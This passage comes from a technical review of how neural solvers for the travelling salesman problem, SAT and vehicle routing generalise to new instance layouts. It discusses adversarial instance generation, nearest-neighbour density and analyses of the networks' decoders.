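Their second result concerns a natural remedy, which is to train a specialist for each kind of layout and combine them. Suppose that for $n$ cities there are $n^k$ solvers, that each takes at most $n^c$ steps, and that at least one of them finds the optimal tour of any given instance. Running them all and keeping the shortest tour takes about $n^{k+c}$ steps, which is still polynomial. This would be a fast exact algorithm for an NP-hard problem, so P would equal NP. (If the solvers differ from one size to the next, the argument also needs a fast way to list them for each $n$.)

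This argument applies equally to learned and classical solvers. It rules out a perfect collection of fast classical solvers, including any number of copies of LKH with different settings, so it cannot explain why learned solvers degrade more than classical ones when the layout changes.

Li and Zhang prove the approximate version of their result only for problems where no polynomial-time algorithm reaches the desired accuracy. On planar instances, the polynomial-time algorithms of Arora and Mitchell can reach any accuracy short of an exact optimum. The approximate version therefore does not apply to the planar TSP, the problem Li and Zhang's paper is about, and does not cover the losses of a few percent that make up most of the measured degradation.

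Li and Zhang also write that the number of solvers needed grows at least exponentially with the number of cities, $n$, but their proof rules out only polynomial growth. For example, $n^{\log_2 n}$ eventually outgrows every polynomial, yet it grows much more slowly than $2^n$. At 1,000 cities, the first is about $10^{30}$ and the second about $10^{301}$. The proof also doesn't support their conclusion that a universal solver is out of reach "even for small-scale instances", because it concerns growth as $n$ increases and sets no limit at any particular size.

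### Changing an instance without losing the answer

These theorems prove that missing instances exist under certain conditions, but they do not identify any that harm a particular network. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) search for such harmful instances directly in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*. They take an instance with a known answer and change it to mislead the network, using only changes whose effect on the correct answer follows from a simple rule. This avoids solving every changed instance from scratch, which would make the search very slow.

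Most of their experiments use Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula consists of clauses that must all hold. Each clause joins *literals* with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. For example,

$$(a \text{ or } b \text{ or not } c) \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c)$$

is satisfiable, because $a$ = true makes both clauses true. With two further clauses, (not $a$) and (not $c$), it becomes unsatisfiable.

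The rules for changing a formula are:

- If the formula is satisfiable and the attacker knows a solution, the attacker can add or remove literals as long as each clause keeps one that the solution makes true.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the attacker can delete literals as long as no clause becomes empty, because this only makes the clauses harder to satisfy.
- The attacker can also add clauses to an unsatisfiable formula, which can't make it satisfiable.

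In the example, the attacker could delete $b$ from the first clause or add "not $b$" to the second, since both clauses would still contain $a$. These rules preserve the correct answer however large the change is, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to make small changes because large ones may alter what the picture shows.

For the TSP, the attacker adds new cities. Placing a new city $Z$ between cities $A$ and $B$ lengthens a tour by

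$$\Delta(A,B) = d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) - d(A,B),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two cities. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on the optimal tour and that $\Delta(P,Q)$ is smaller than $\Delta(A,B)$ for every other pair of cities. Then inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ gives the optimal tour of the enlarged instance.

To see why, let $L$ be the length of the old optimal tour, and suppose the new optimal tour has $Z$ between two other cities, $R$ and $S$. Removing $Z$ leaves a tour of the old cities, whose length is at least $L$, so the new tour has length at least $L + \Delta(R,S)$. Inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ in the old optimal tour gives a tour of length $L + \Delta(P,Q)$, which is shorter, so the supposed tour was not optimal.

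Take four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The optimal tour follows the sides and has length 4. The table gives the extra length for two possible positions of $Z$, both inside the square and above the middle of the bottom side:

| Cities on either side of $Z$ | $Z$ at height 0.1 | $Z$ at height 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The two bottom corners | 0.020 | 0.166 |
| Two opposite corners | 0.125 | 0.029 |
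| The two left or two right corners | 0.539 | 0.443 |
| The two top corners | 1.059 | 0.720 |

At height 0.1, the bottom side has the smallest value, so the new optimal tour has length 4.020. At height 0.3, a pair of opposite corners has a smaller value than the bottom side, so the basic rule does not determine the new optimal tour. But with straight-line distances, an optimal tour visits the outermost cities in their order around the outline, so it never goes from one corner through $Z$ to the opposite one. Geisler and colleagues therefore allow the attacker to ignore such pairs. The bottom side then has the smallest remaining value, and the new optimal length is 4.166.

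The rule can produce only some of the instances near the original one, because it rejects every city whose best place in the tour is at all doubtful. The accepted cities should be easy to handle, since inserting each one into the old optimal tour where it adds the least length gives an optimal tour of the enlarged instance. So if a network fails on the enlarged instance, the difficulty comes from the way it builds its answer.

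### What the attacks did

The main target was NeuroSAT, a graph neural network that Daniel Selsam and colleagues published in 2019. It has one node for each literal and one for each clause. Linked nodes exchange information for 26 rounds before the network predicts whether the formula is satisfiable. The training generator adds random clauses until an exact solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, then makes a small change to the last clause to produce a satisfiable version. Geisler and colleagues trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Yehuda's theorem does not strictly cover this generator, since an exact solver supplied the answers. Geisler and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the same concern applies, because an efficient generator could also have produced any sparse sample of formulas.

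The attack treats each possible link between a literal and a clause as a number from 0 to 1. For up to 500 steps, it adjusts these numbers in the direction that most increases the network's error, then converts them into actual additions and deletions. It could change 5% of the literals, or add 25% more clauses to unsatisfiable formulas. The table compares standard training, training with 10% more ordinary data, and ten further rounds of training that included attacked formulas.

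| Test formulas | Standard training | 10% more data | Training on attacked formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables, unchanged | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, random changes | 86.4% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables, unchanged | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, random changes | 78.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
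| 100–300 variables, unchanged | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| SATLIB, a public library | 66.1% | 66.2% | 63.7% |
| UNI3SAT, random three-literal clauses | 86.0% | 85.1% | 86.9% |

Half of the generated formulas are satisfiable, so guessing would score 50%. Random changes lower the network's accuracy by less than three percentage points, while the attack, with changes of the same size, lowers it to 50% or below.

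The attack caused most of its errors on satisfiable formulas. A single step reduced the network's accuracy on them from 79% to 26%, and the full attack reduced it to below 20%. Changing only 0.2% of the literals was enough to bring accuracy on these formulas below 50%. On unsatisfiable formulas, deleting literals caused the network to misclassify about 30%. Selsam and colleagues had suggested that NeuroSAT predicts "satisfiable" only when it finds a solution. If so, the attack on satisfiable formulas works mainly by preventing the network from finding one.

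The attack found formulas that were hard for NeuroSAT but not hard in general. Two classical solvers, MiniSat and Glucose, refuted the attacked unsatisfiable formulas in about a seventh to two fifths of the time they needed for the originals. On satisfiable formulas, Glucose took about as long as before and MiniSat took somewhat longer.

Geisler and colleagues attacked two TSP networks by adding up to five cities to each map. DTSP decides whether a map of 20 to 40 cities has a tour no longer than a given length, which is set 2% above or below the optimum. When a short enough tour existed, the attack misled DTSP in most cases. ConvTSP is a heatmap solver, and the attack raised its gap on 20-city maps above 2%. This failure is mild, since furthest insertion has a gap of 2.3% on ordinary uniform maps, and adding five cities also makes a 20-city map a quarter larger.

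### Ordinary changes of distribution in SAT

NeuroSAT fails on larger formulas even without an adversarial attack. In *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) trained it on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and tested it on balanced sets of larger ones from the same generator. Its accuracy was 93–96% at the training size, 65–74% with 40 to 100 variables and 54–59% with 100 to 200. The ranges cover twelve versions of the network, each trained on formulas with a low or high value of some structural measure.

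They also tested other kinds of formula. Another graph network, GIN, had these accuracies across eight such versions:

| Source of the formulas | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Popularity-Similarity, an imitation of industrial formulas | 87–95% |
| Random clauses of three literals | 88–94% |
| Community Attachment, another imitation of industrial formulas | 64–76% |
| Vertex cover | 56–66% |
| Dominating set | 55–65% |
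| Colouring a network | 48–60% |
| Finding a clique | 49–57% |
| Symmetries of a network | 47–54% |

GIN transferred well to random clauses and to one of the imitations, but it was often no better than guessing on formulas that encode problems about networks. These are also ordinary formulas that nobody designed to make it fail.

As with layouts in routing, some formulas outside the training distribution were easier than those inside it. Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on random formulas with about 4.7 clauses per variable, where satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are hard to separate. It scored 95.5% at that ratio, 97.6% at 3.5 clauses per variable and 99.4% at 6.

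Another of their experiments produced something close to the reliance on superficial features that Yehuda and colleagues warn about. Fu and colleagues made the training formulas about 16% longer by adding clauses that a classical solver derives while working on them. NeuroSAT then scored 99.9% on random formulas with such clauses added and 50.0% on the same kind of formulas without them. The network had evidently learned something about the added clauses, which may contain much of the answer because they come from the solver's work on the formula. Fu and colleagues instead suspect that a change in the structure of the formulas explains the result.

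Some of these failures may come from the network's design rather than its training data. A graph network cannot distinguish two literals if their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours and so on all look the same. For example, the conditions $x_1 = x_3$, $x_1 \neq x_2$ and $x_2 \neq x_3$ can be satisfied together, but changing the last one to $x_2 = x_3$ makes them contradictory. When either set is written as clauses, every literal appears in exactly two clauses of two literals, so a network that uses only those links computes the same output for both formulas. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* that such pairs exist even for much more powerful graph networks. They point out that this limit is separate from NP-hardness, since a moderately more powerful network can distinguish all formulas in some NP-complete kinds of SAT.

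An ordinary graph network must give the same value to literals it cannot distinguish, so it cannot output a solution that needs them to differ. To find out how often this matters, one study took satisfiable formulas, forced all indistinguishable literals to have the same value, and checked whether a solution remained. Nearly all random formulas passed, usually after three or four rounds of message passing, but only 234 of 448 formulas from the international SAT competitions did.

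Geisler and colleagues left open whether NeuroSAT was fragile because of its data or because it lacked expressive power. Their attacked formulas are random ones with a few changes, so this limit is unlikely to be the main cause of the fragility they found. It may well be a cause on industrial formulas. Passing the test is necessary, but a network that passes can still fail to learn a good rule. Peltonen and Wattenhofer also show that a random generator is a poor place to look for the problem, because it almost never produces the repetitive structures that reveal it. Routing networks that take coordinates as input should rarely run into this limit, because two customers seldom have the same position.

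### Does a searched instance predict ordinary degradation?

Adversarial search shows that bad instances exist but not how often they occur, so it doesn't measure the average loss on a new generator. Such instances were rare in the NeuroSAT experiments. When changes were limited to 1% of the literals, it took an average of 1,257 tries for a random change to a satisfiable formula to do as much damage as one attack, and 9,532 when the limit was 5%. Geisler and colleagues stopped counting at 20,000 tries, so the true averages may be higher. A distribution shift that alters formulas at random would hardly ever produce these cases, but one that alters them systematically might.

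Training on attacked instances gives more direct evidence, because it should also help with ordinary shifts if both kinds of failure have a common cause. The benefit for NeuroSAT was small. Compared with standard training, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on formulas with 100 to 300 variables and by 0.9 points on UNI3SAT, but fell by 2.4 points on SATLIB, where results varied by several points between runs. The extra rounds also lengthened training by 17%, while the standard training used for comparison got 10% more data, so the attacked formulas may not account for all of the gains.

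Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, tried a similar approach on routing solvers built on POMO. Their attack moves the cities in the direction that makes the network's solutions worse. Their problems have two or three objectives, and a solver returns a set of trade-offs between them. The gap compares the quality of that set with the result of a classical solver, based on LKH for routing.

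For one solver on 100 cities with three objectives, the gap was 4.31% on uniform instances and 5.27% on attacked ones, but only 2.84% and 3.31% on two skewed distributions that were also new to it. In this case the attack did not predict even the direction of the change under an ordinary shift. The skewed distributions may have been easier, but separating hardness from degradation would require specialist solvers trained on those distributions. On clustered instances from a mixture of Gaussians, the gap did grow as the clusters spread over a wider area.

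Wei Liu and colleagues then continued training on an equal mixture of uniform and attacked instances. On clustered instances with 100 cities and two costs, the gap of a solver called PMOCO fell from 1.40% to 0.06%. It also fell on larger instances, but not only on clustered ones:

| Solver and size | Uniform, before and after | Clustered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PMOCO, 150 cities | 1.69% → 0.81% | 1.63% → 0.89% |
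| PMOCO, 200 cities | 2.29% → 2.17% | 2.07% → 1.47% |
| CNH, 150 cities | 1.48% → 0.63% | 1.49% → 0.92% |
| CNH, 200 cities | 2.21% → 1.54% | 2.18% → 1.60% |

In three of the four rows, the improvement was larger on the familiar uniform layout than on the clustered one. This suggests that the method improved the solver in general rather than specifically on new layouts. The original networks used for comparison had no additional training, so more training on uniform instances might have achieved part of the gain.

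This kind of search can also find hard instances for classical solvers. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) looked for instances that make exact solvers slow, using general-purpose optimisers that only measure how long the solver takes. One 20-city TSP instance took Concorde 8.0 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for a hard instance from a random search of the same size. The slowest of the 58 TSPLIB instances they measured took 2.2 seconds, although it has 229 cities. The searched instances are tables of distances and need not correspond to points on a map. For SAT, the search found a formula that took the fastest of three solvers 12 seconds, 26 times as long as the hardest random one.

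An exact solver takes longer on such an instance but still returns the right answer, whereas a network with a fixed number of steps takes the usual time and returns a wrong answer or a worse solution. The results otherwise resemble those for networks. A fourth solver solved the hard SAT formula in only 0.63 seconds, and a scheduling instance that took one solver 18.2 seconds took a different solver 0.33 seconds. But some larger scheduling instances were hard for both scheduling solvers, although the search had used only one of them.

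An instance found by search can be hard only for the random seeds used to find it. Concorde makes random choices, and one TSP instance that took 10.0 seconds with the seeds used in the search took 1.3 seconds with new ones. Fravel and colleagues therefore recommend testing every such instance on seeds not used in the search. For a learned solver, the equivalent test uses a second network trained on the same generator from different starting weights. If the second network also does badly on instances found against the first, the cause is probably the training data or the network design, and an ordinary change of generator is more likely to reveal the problem.

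## How uniform training data favours nearest-neighbour choices

Li and Zhang propose that training on uniform instances teaches a solver to prefer the nearest point. In a uniform instance, the optimal tour joins about 87% of the points to their nearest neighbour. A solver can therefore do well in training by following this preference, and it gets little practice in recognising when the nearest point is the wrong choice. If this explanation is right, the solver should fail on layouts where the nearest point is usually wrong.

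### Nearest-neighbour density

The figure of 87% is the average nearest-neighbour density of uniform instances. Some points have several equally near neighbours, as often happens when points lie on a regular pattern, so Li and Zhang's general definition is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N(i) \cap T(i)|}{|N(i)|},$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of nearest neighbours of point $i$ and $T(i)$ contains the two points next to it in the optimal tour. A point with two equally near neighbours counts as one half if the tour joins it to only one of them.

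Li and Zhang measured these average densities:

| Layout | 20 points | 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.869 | 0.874 |
| Normal (one bell-shaped cloud) | 0.854 | 0.870 |
| Convolution (uniform points, each with a random normal shift) | 0.851 | 0.864 |
| Scale-free | 0.760 | 0.757 |

The scale-free instances come from networks that grow by attaching new nodes mainly to nodes that already have many links. The density of uniform points varies less between instances as the number of points grows, so a larger training set of large uniform instances would add very few low-density ones.

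A density of 0.87 means that 87% of points are next to their nearest neighbour in the tour. Because every tour can run in either direction, that neighbour is, on average, the point the solver has just come from in half of these cases, so the overall nearest point comes next in only about 44% of steps. The nearest *unvisited* point must be the right next step more often than that, but the density does not measure how often.

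Li and Zhang also try to prove that the density must be high in large uniform instances. The average distances from a point to its first, second and third nearest neighbours are about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, $0.75/\sqrt{n}$ and $0.94/\sqrt{n}$. If half of each edge belongs to each of its ends, a point joined to its nearest neighbour accounts for at least $0.625/\sqrt{n}$ of the tour on average, and any other point for at least $0.844/\sqrt{n}$. The whole tour is about $0.7124\sqrt{n}$ long, so

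$$0.625\,\rho + 0.844\,(1-\rho) \le 0.7124,$$

which gives $\rho \ge 0.60$. The argument has a gap, because it uses averages over all points for two groups that the tour itself selects. The optimal tour may skip the nearest neighbour mostly where the second and third are hardly further away, and then the second figure is too high. The measured value of 0.87 doesn't depend on this proof.

### Two rows of points

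A small example shows how a low density can mislead a greedy solver. Take two parallel rows of 25 points, with 0.059 between neighbours in a row and 0.035 between the rows, and place each point directly opposite one in the other row. All 50 points lie on the outline of a long, thin rectangle, so the optimal tour follows the outline, up one row and down the other. Its length is

$$2 \times 24 \times 0.059 + 2 \times 0.035 \approx 2.90.$$

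A greedy solver that starts at a corner first crosses to the opposite point, because that is nearest. It then moves one place along, crosses back, and continues in a zigzag to the far end. By then it has visited every point and must travel the whole length back to the start. The length is

$$25 \times 0.035 + 24 \times 0.059 + 1.416 \approx 3.71,$$

a gap of about 28%. The nearest neighbour of every point is the one opposite, and the optimal tour makes that connection only at the four corners, so the density is 4/50, or 0.08. The correct next point is still very close. Along a row, it is tied for second nearest.

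Li and Zhang took the idea from drilling problems. In a280, a TSPLIB drilling instance, many of the holes lie in parallel rows. Their own construction also places half of the points at equal intervals on each of two parallel lines, but they give a density of $2/n$ rather than $4/n$. The correct value depends on how the rows line up. The distances in the example match two lines parallel to the diagonal of the unit square, one 0.05 vertically above the other. If the points on both lines have the same horizontal coordinates, the rows are slightly offset rather than directly opposite. With 44 to 80 points, the nearest neighbour of almost every point is then one place further along in the other row, and the optimal tour joins only two points to their nearest neighbours.

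Below that range the density is $4/n$ for the offset rows too, apart from a tie at 42 points. From 84 points on, neighbours in the same row are closer together than the rows are, so the density jumps to 1 for both arrangements. A greedy solver then finds the optimal tour from any corner if the rows are directly opposite, but from only two of the four corners if they are offset. To keep the density low for larger $n$, the rows have to be closer together.

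### Results on two-line instances

The tests used 50 points, a size at which the construction works. To get varied instances, Li and Zhang choose a random slope and distance for the two lines, shift some points by a large random amount and the rest by a small one, and rotate the result. This can produce densities from 0.06 to 0.90. They tested published solvers trained on uniform points, then fine-tuned each solver after replacing a quarter of its uniform training data with these instances.

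The solvers include POMO, the graph network of Joshi and colleagues (TSP-GNN), a Transformer solver by Xavier Bresson and Thomas Laurent, and CycleFormer, which adapts methods from language modelling. The table gives gaps with greedy decoding before and after fine-tuning:

| Solver | Uniform | Two-line | Convolution | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.37% → 0.39% | 10.0% → 2.0% | 3.5% → 3.4% | 6.1% → 6.5% |
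| TSP-Transformer | 0.25% → 0.19% | 29.8% → 0.6% | 30.7% → 4.3% | 3.0% → 2.1% |
| Pointerformer | 0.37% → 0.35% | 30.9% → 1.2% | 24.7% → 21.5% | 7.2% → 7.0% |
| TSP-GNN | 4.23% → 4.16% | 40.9% → 31.0% | 19.2% → 17.6% | 14.2% → 12.7% |
| CycleFormer | 0.59% → 0.56% | 70.2% → 5.1% | 72.8% → 66.8% | 13.0% → 10.7% |
| CycleFormer, larger | 0.21% → 0.15% | 93.4% → 0.6% | 60.6% → 32.8% | 9.6% → 9.0% |

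(Li and Zhang list 1.965% for the fine-tuned CycleFormer on two-line instances. Its average tour there is 2.065 long and the optimum is 1.965, so the gap should be 5.1%. They seem to have copied the optimal length into the wrong column.)

Fine-tuning shows that most of the loss on two-line instances is degradation. The Transformer had originally trained on about two billion uniform instances. Fine-tuning it on 12.8 million instances, mostly uniform ones, cut its gap on two-line instances from 29.8% to 0.6%. A specialist would presumably do at least as well, so at least 29 points of the original gap came from the training data. TSP-GNN improved much less, although its fine-tuning set was half the size of its original training set.

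The benefit did not extend reliably to other layouts. On the convolution layout, the Transformer closed most of its gap and the larger CycleFormer nearly half, but the other four solvers each closed less than a fifth. On scale-free instances the gains were modest at best, and POMO became slightly worse. Most solvers seem to have learned to handle two-line instances without learning when to reject the nearest point in general.

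### Does low density cause the failures?

Li and Zhang's most direct evidence for their explanation comes from uniform instances alone. They ran the Transformer on 10,000 uniform instances and counted a tour as defective if its gap exceeded 0.1%. Defects were generally more common at low densities. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, because unusually high densities are also rare and the Transformer handled those instances well. But high-density instances, where the optimal tour mostly follows nearest neighbours, are probably easy for any solver, greedy or not.

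Density is a poor predictor of solvers' gaps across layouts. The convolution layout has nearly the same density as the uniform one (0.864 compared with 0.874), yet five of the six solvers had gaps between 19% and 73% on it. Those five all did better on scale-free instances, which have a much lower density. A difference of one percentage point can hardly explain a rise in CycleFormer's gap from 0.6% on the uniform layout to 73% on the convolution layout, especially as the normal layout's density lies between the two. Li and Zhang nevertheless regard the small drop in density as further support for their measure.

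The length of the optimal tour fits the results better. It averages 5.69 on uniform instances and 4.71 on scale-free ones, but only 1.97 on two-line and 1.92 on convolution instances, so most points in those last two layouts must be packed closely together or lie near a line. This resembles what happens when the number of points in the square grows. With only four layouts, this is only a plausible alternative, but it explains the convolution results, which the density does not.

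Short tours also inflate percentage gaps, because the same detour is a larger share of the total. *The Bright Side of Simple Heuristics for the TSP* (Frieze and Pegden, 2024) proves that nearest neighbour's worst ratios to the optimum occur only when the optimal tour is unusually short. But this inflation is too small to explain the results here, because the Transformer's errors also grew about fortyfold in absolute length. Its tours were 0.014 longer than the optimum on uniform instances and 0.575 longer on two-line ones.

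### The solvers do not behave like nearest neighbour

The solvers must have learned when to reject the nearest point on uniform layouts, so Li and Zhang's description of them as always choosing it cannot be literally right. *Learning to Optimise General TSP Instances* (2020) reports a gap of 22.8% for nearest neighbour on uniform instances of 50 points, whereas five of the six solvers had gaps below 0.6%. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also found that the internal values of several such networks distinguish the optimal next point from one that is merely nearest.

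The two-row calculation also shows that density is a weak predictor of how badly nearest neighbour performs. Its tour is about 28% longer than the optimal tour on the two rows, where density is 0.08, and 23% longer on uniform points, where density is 0.87. The absolute excess is about 0.8 on the two rows and 1.3 on uniform points.

Some solvers did worse than this on two-line instances. The larger CycleFormer's tours were on average 1.83 longer than the optimum. On one synthetic drilling instance that Li and Zhang illustrate, the gap was 50% for the Transformer and 92% for the standard CycleFormer. These instances are not exactly two rows, so the comparison is rough, but a zigzag and one long return would not normally add this much length. Ba and colleagues likewise report that solvers trained on a narrow range of instances can do worse than nearest neighbour, which would be impossible if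 they simply copied it.

Beam search keeps the 1,000 most probable partial tours at each step instead of one. It removed about nine tenths of the Transformer's gap on uniform instances but only about a third on two-line instances, where the gap fell from 29.8% to 19.3%. If the network had ranked the correct point a close second to the nearest one, a beam of this size should have found much better tours.

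### Why solvers with the same kind of training data differ

All the solvers in the table trained on uniform points, but their gaps on two-line instances ranged from 10% to 93%. The density of the training data cannot explain that range, because it was the same for every solver. The solvers differ in their networks, training methods and number of training instances, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

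POMO and the Attention Model have essentially the same network, and both train by reinforcement learning on uniformly distributed points. Yet the Attention Model's gap was about six times POMO's on the clustered instances used by Askari and colleagues. A solver's training method must therefore matter, in addition to its data and architecture.

Model size has no consistent effect on performance on non-uniform instances. Li and Zhang report that the larger CycleFormer does better than the standard one on uniform instances but worse on two-line ones, and they warn against enlarging models without attending to the data. But the larger version also did better on the convolution and scale-free layouts, and its gap on the single drilling instance they illustrate was 28%, compared with 92% for the standard version. Qing Luo and colleagues cut the gap on clustered 100-city instances by more than half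 by widening a 42-layer decoder from 128 to 512.

### When a preference for near points helps

A preference for nearby points often helps on new layouts. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) found that more than 94% of steps in optimal tours on uniform instances lead to one of the five nearest points, and more than 99% to one of the ten nearest. The pattern was similar on other layouts. *INViT* (2024) also found that steps in optimal routes seldom go beyond the 15 nearest points, whatever the instance's size or layout.

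*Beyond the Heatmap* turned this pattern into a heatmap without training a network. The heatmap gives each edge a probability based only on whether it leads to the nearest point, the second nearest and so on, using frequencies from uniform instances. A search tuned on uniform instances then improves the tours. On clustered instances of 500 cities, the gap was 0.51%, compared with 0.88% for a heatmap from the diffusion solver DIFUSCO with the same kind of search. DIFUSCO did better on all three non-uniform layouts at 1,000 cities, but the simple heatmap did better at 10,000. Most of the tour quality comes from the search, since even an empty heatmap gave a gap of 0.79% on the clustered instances of 500 cities, but the fixed preference for near points learned from uniform data still reduced that gap.

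Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Purity Law for Generalizable Neural TSP Solvers*, found another local pattern that holds across layouts. For each edge, they drew a circle with that edge as its diameter and counted the other points inside. In optimal tours on four kinds of layout, with 20 to 1,000 points, about 92% of edges had empty circles. The edge from any point to its nearest neighbour always has an empty circle, because any point inside would be closer. Many longer edges also have empty circles, including those along the two rows in the example.

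When they changed the training of three solvers to favour such edges, still using only uniform instances, the gaps mostly fell. For the Attention Model trained on 100 cities, the gap fell from 7.66% to 6.07% on clustered 100-city instances and from 5.07% to 4.61% on uniform ones. Training on 50 cities gave less consistent results. Wenzhao Liu and colleagues also tested INViT, which considers only nearby points. With ordinary training on 100 uniform cities, its gap on clustered instances of 1,000 cities was 8.4%, compared with 38.0% for the Attention Model and 47.5% for Pointerformer. This suggests that attention to nearby points is not the main weakness, since INViT relies on it most and had the smallest gap.

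On the two-line instances, solvers must choose correctly among the few nearest points. A rule that does this well at the spacing typical of uniformly distributed points may break down on other layouts even if it isn't especially greedy. Unfamiliar spacing seems a better general explanation than a preference for the nearest point, though that preference may do additional harm on the two-line instances.

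### Separating greed from unfamiliarity

Li and Zhang's instances, with densities from 0.06 to 0.90, cannot show whether a solver fails because it is greedy or because the layout is unfamiliar. The instances look less like two lines as density rises, so density and familiarity change together. A better test would move the two rows of 25 points from 0.05 to 0.07 apart and change nothing else. The layout would be just as unfamiliar and the optimal tour only about 1% longer, but the density would jump from 0.08 to 1 because the nearest points would now lie along the rows. A greedy solver should then find nearly optimal tours, while one that fails because the layout is unfamiliar should do about as badly as before.

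If uniform training data favours nearest-neighbour choices, a greedy solver's first mistake on an instance should be to take the nearest unvisited point when the optimal tour goes elsewhere. An unfamiliar layout could also cause other mistakes, such as skipping a nearest point that belongs next or jumping across the map for no reason.

The fine-tuning experiment also needs a control. A second copy of each solver could train on the same number of instances from another dense, unfamiliar layout, such as two rows further apart. If this copy's gap on the original two-line instances fell just as much, the benefit would come from practice with thin parallel rows, not from learning to reject the nearest point.

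## What the networks compute and where it fails on new layouts

In September 2026, Askari and colleagues investigated why solvers with the same training data fail so differently on new layouts. They compared the shapes of the tours built by the Attention Model, POMO and LEHD, then read and altered the numbers inside each network as it chose the next city. Each solver built one greedy tour per instance.

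### Measuring the shape of a tour

The first measure uses the depth of each point. Removing the points on the convex hull exposes a second layer of outermost points, and repeating this sorts all the points into layers. Askari and colleagues group the layers into equal bands of depth and count an oscillation each time a tour leaves the outermost band, gets at least halfway to the centre and comes back out.

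The second measure is the angle at the starting city from the direction of the second city to the direction of the current city, counted without resetting after a full turn. If the average over many instances keeps falling as the tour proceeds, the solver tends to go clockwise.

The third is the hull order. Optimal tours always keep this order because they never cross themselves. If two edges crossed, replacing them with two that do not cross would shorten the tour. A tour can keep the hull order and still be far from optimal.

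### A sweep through the layers

On the TSP, POMO visits cities clockwise and the Attention Model visits them anticlockwise. Both move between outer and inner layers far more often than LEHD does, and the difference grows with the number of cities.

The direction does not affect a tour's length or imply an unusual shape. Seen from its start, any tour without crossings turns through the interior angle at that point, and in a polygon with 100 corners these angles average $98 \times 180° / 100 \approx 176°$. A perfect solver that always went clockwise would also produce a steadily falling angle, while one that went clockwise on half of the instances would average about zero. The angle therefore shows that POMO and the Attention Model have each settled on one direction, and only the movement between layers distinguishes the shape of their tours. The choice of direction may be an accident of training,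 because the Attention Model goes mildly clockwise on the CVRP.

Askari and colleagues argue that this pattern works on uniform points but forces needless jumps on clustered ones, where the next point of the sweep may be in a different cluster. The solver then has to come back later for the points it left behind. Their figures for 100 cities fit this description:

| Solver | Crossings per tour, uniform | Crossings per tour, clustered | Hull order broken, uniform | Hull order broken, clustered |
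|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 0.20 | 13.61 | 0.03% | 39.81% |
| POMO | 0.06 | 1.19 | 0.08% | 8.26% |
| LEHD | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.63% | 12.71% |
| POMO, trained on clusters | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| LEHD, trained on clusters | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.34% | 0.70% |

How often a network breaks the hull order is a poor guide to the length of its tours, however. On clusters, LEHD breaks it more often than POMO, but its gap is only about a fifth as large. On 500 uniform cities, the Attention Model breaks it in 1% of tours and has a gap of 21%, while LEHD breaks it in 15% and has a gap of 1.6%.

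After retraining on clusters, POMO still goes clockwise, but it now moves between the outer and inner layers of each cluster. Askari and colleagues infer that it treats each cluster as a separate small problem. Because they changed only the training data, the change in its path is good evidence that the data shape the pattern. It is not evidence that the pattern makes tours long, since the retrained POMO oscillates more within clusters than the original did and its tours through clustered points are much shorter. Frequent oscillation could be a symptom of bad tours, or it could be harmless. Finding out would require suppressing the sweep and measuring the gap again, which the study does not do for POMO.

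### One set of embeddings for every decision

Askari and colleagues attribute the rigid pattern to both solvers' light decoders, which use the same embeddings at every step. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Light Decoder-based Solvers for Vehicle Routing Problems* why reusing the embeddings could lead to bad decisions.

Halfway through a tour, the best way to finish depends only on the current point, the end point, the unvisited points and, in vehicle routing, the remaining capacity. The embeddings still contain information about the visited points, because the attention layers mixed it in at the beginning. As the tour continues, the context shrinks and more of this stored information becomes out of date. Language models also store and reuse earlier computations, but their context grows with every word, so the stored information stays relevant.

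The decoder can do little to correct this. Leaving aside that it has several attention heads, it computes its query as

$$q = \sum_i u_i(c)\, v_i,$$

where $c$ describes the current state, $u_i$ is the attention weight of point $i$, and $v_i$ is a vector computed from that point's embedding. The state can change the weights but not the vectors, so every query is a mixture of the same fixed ingredients.

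The experiments support only part of this argument. Huang and colleagues added 100 irrelevant customers to CVRP instances with 100 customers, ran the encoder on all 200 and let the decoder use only the original 100. POMO's gap rose from 1.00% to 1.88%. It would probably have risen more if irrelevant information in the embeddings were the main problem. Keeping the same number of irrelevant points through most of LEHD's decoder raised its gap from 3.65% to 12.95%, but LEHD had never trained with such points, whereas POMO's embeddings always include visited points.

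Huang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are good but the decoder is too simple to use them. In a version of POMO without normalisation layers, adding two encoder layers reduced the gap on 1,000 customers from 33.3% to 30.2%, while a stronger decoder reduced it to 18.1%. But when they fine-tuned the standard POMO on large instances, the gap at that size was 9.6% if they adjusted only the encoder and 15.2% if they adjusted only the decoder. They see this as further evidence that the decoder is defective, but it would fit equally well with embeddings that do not suit large instances.

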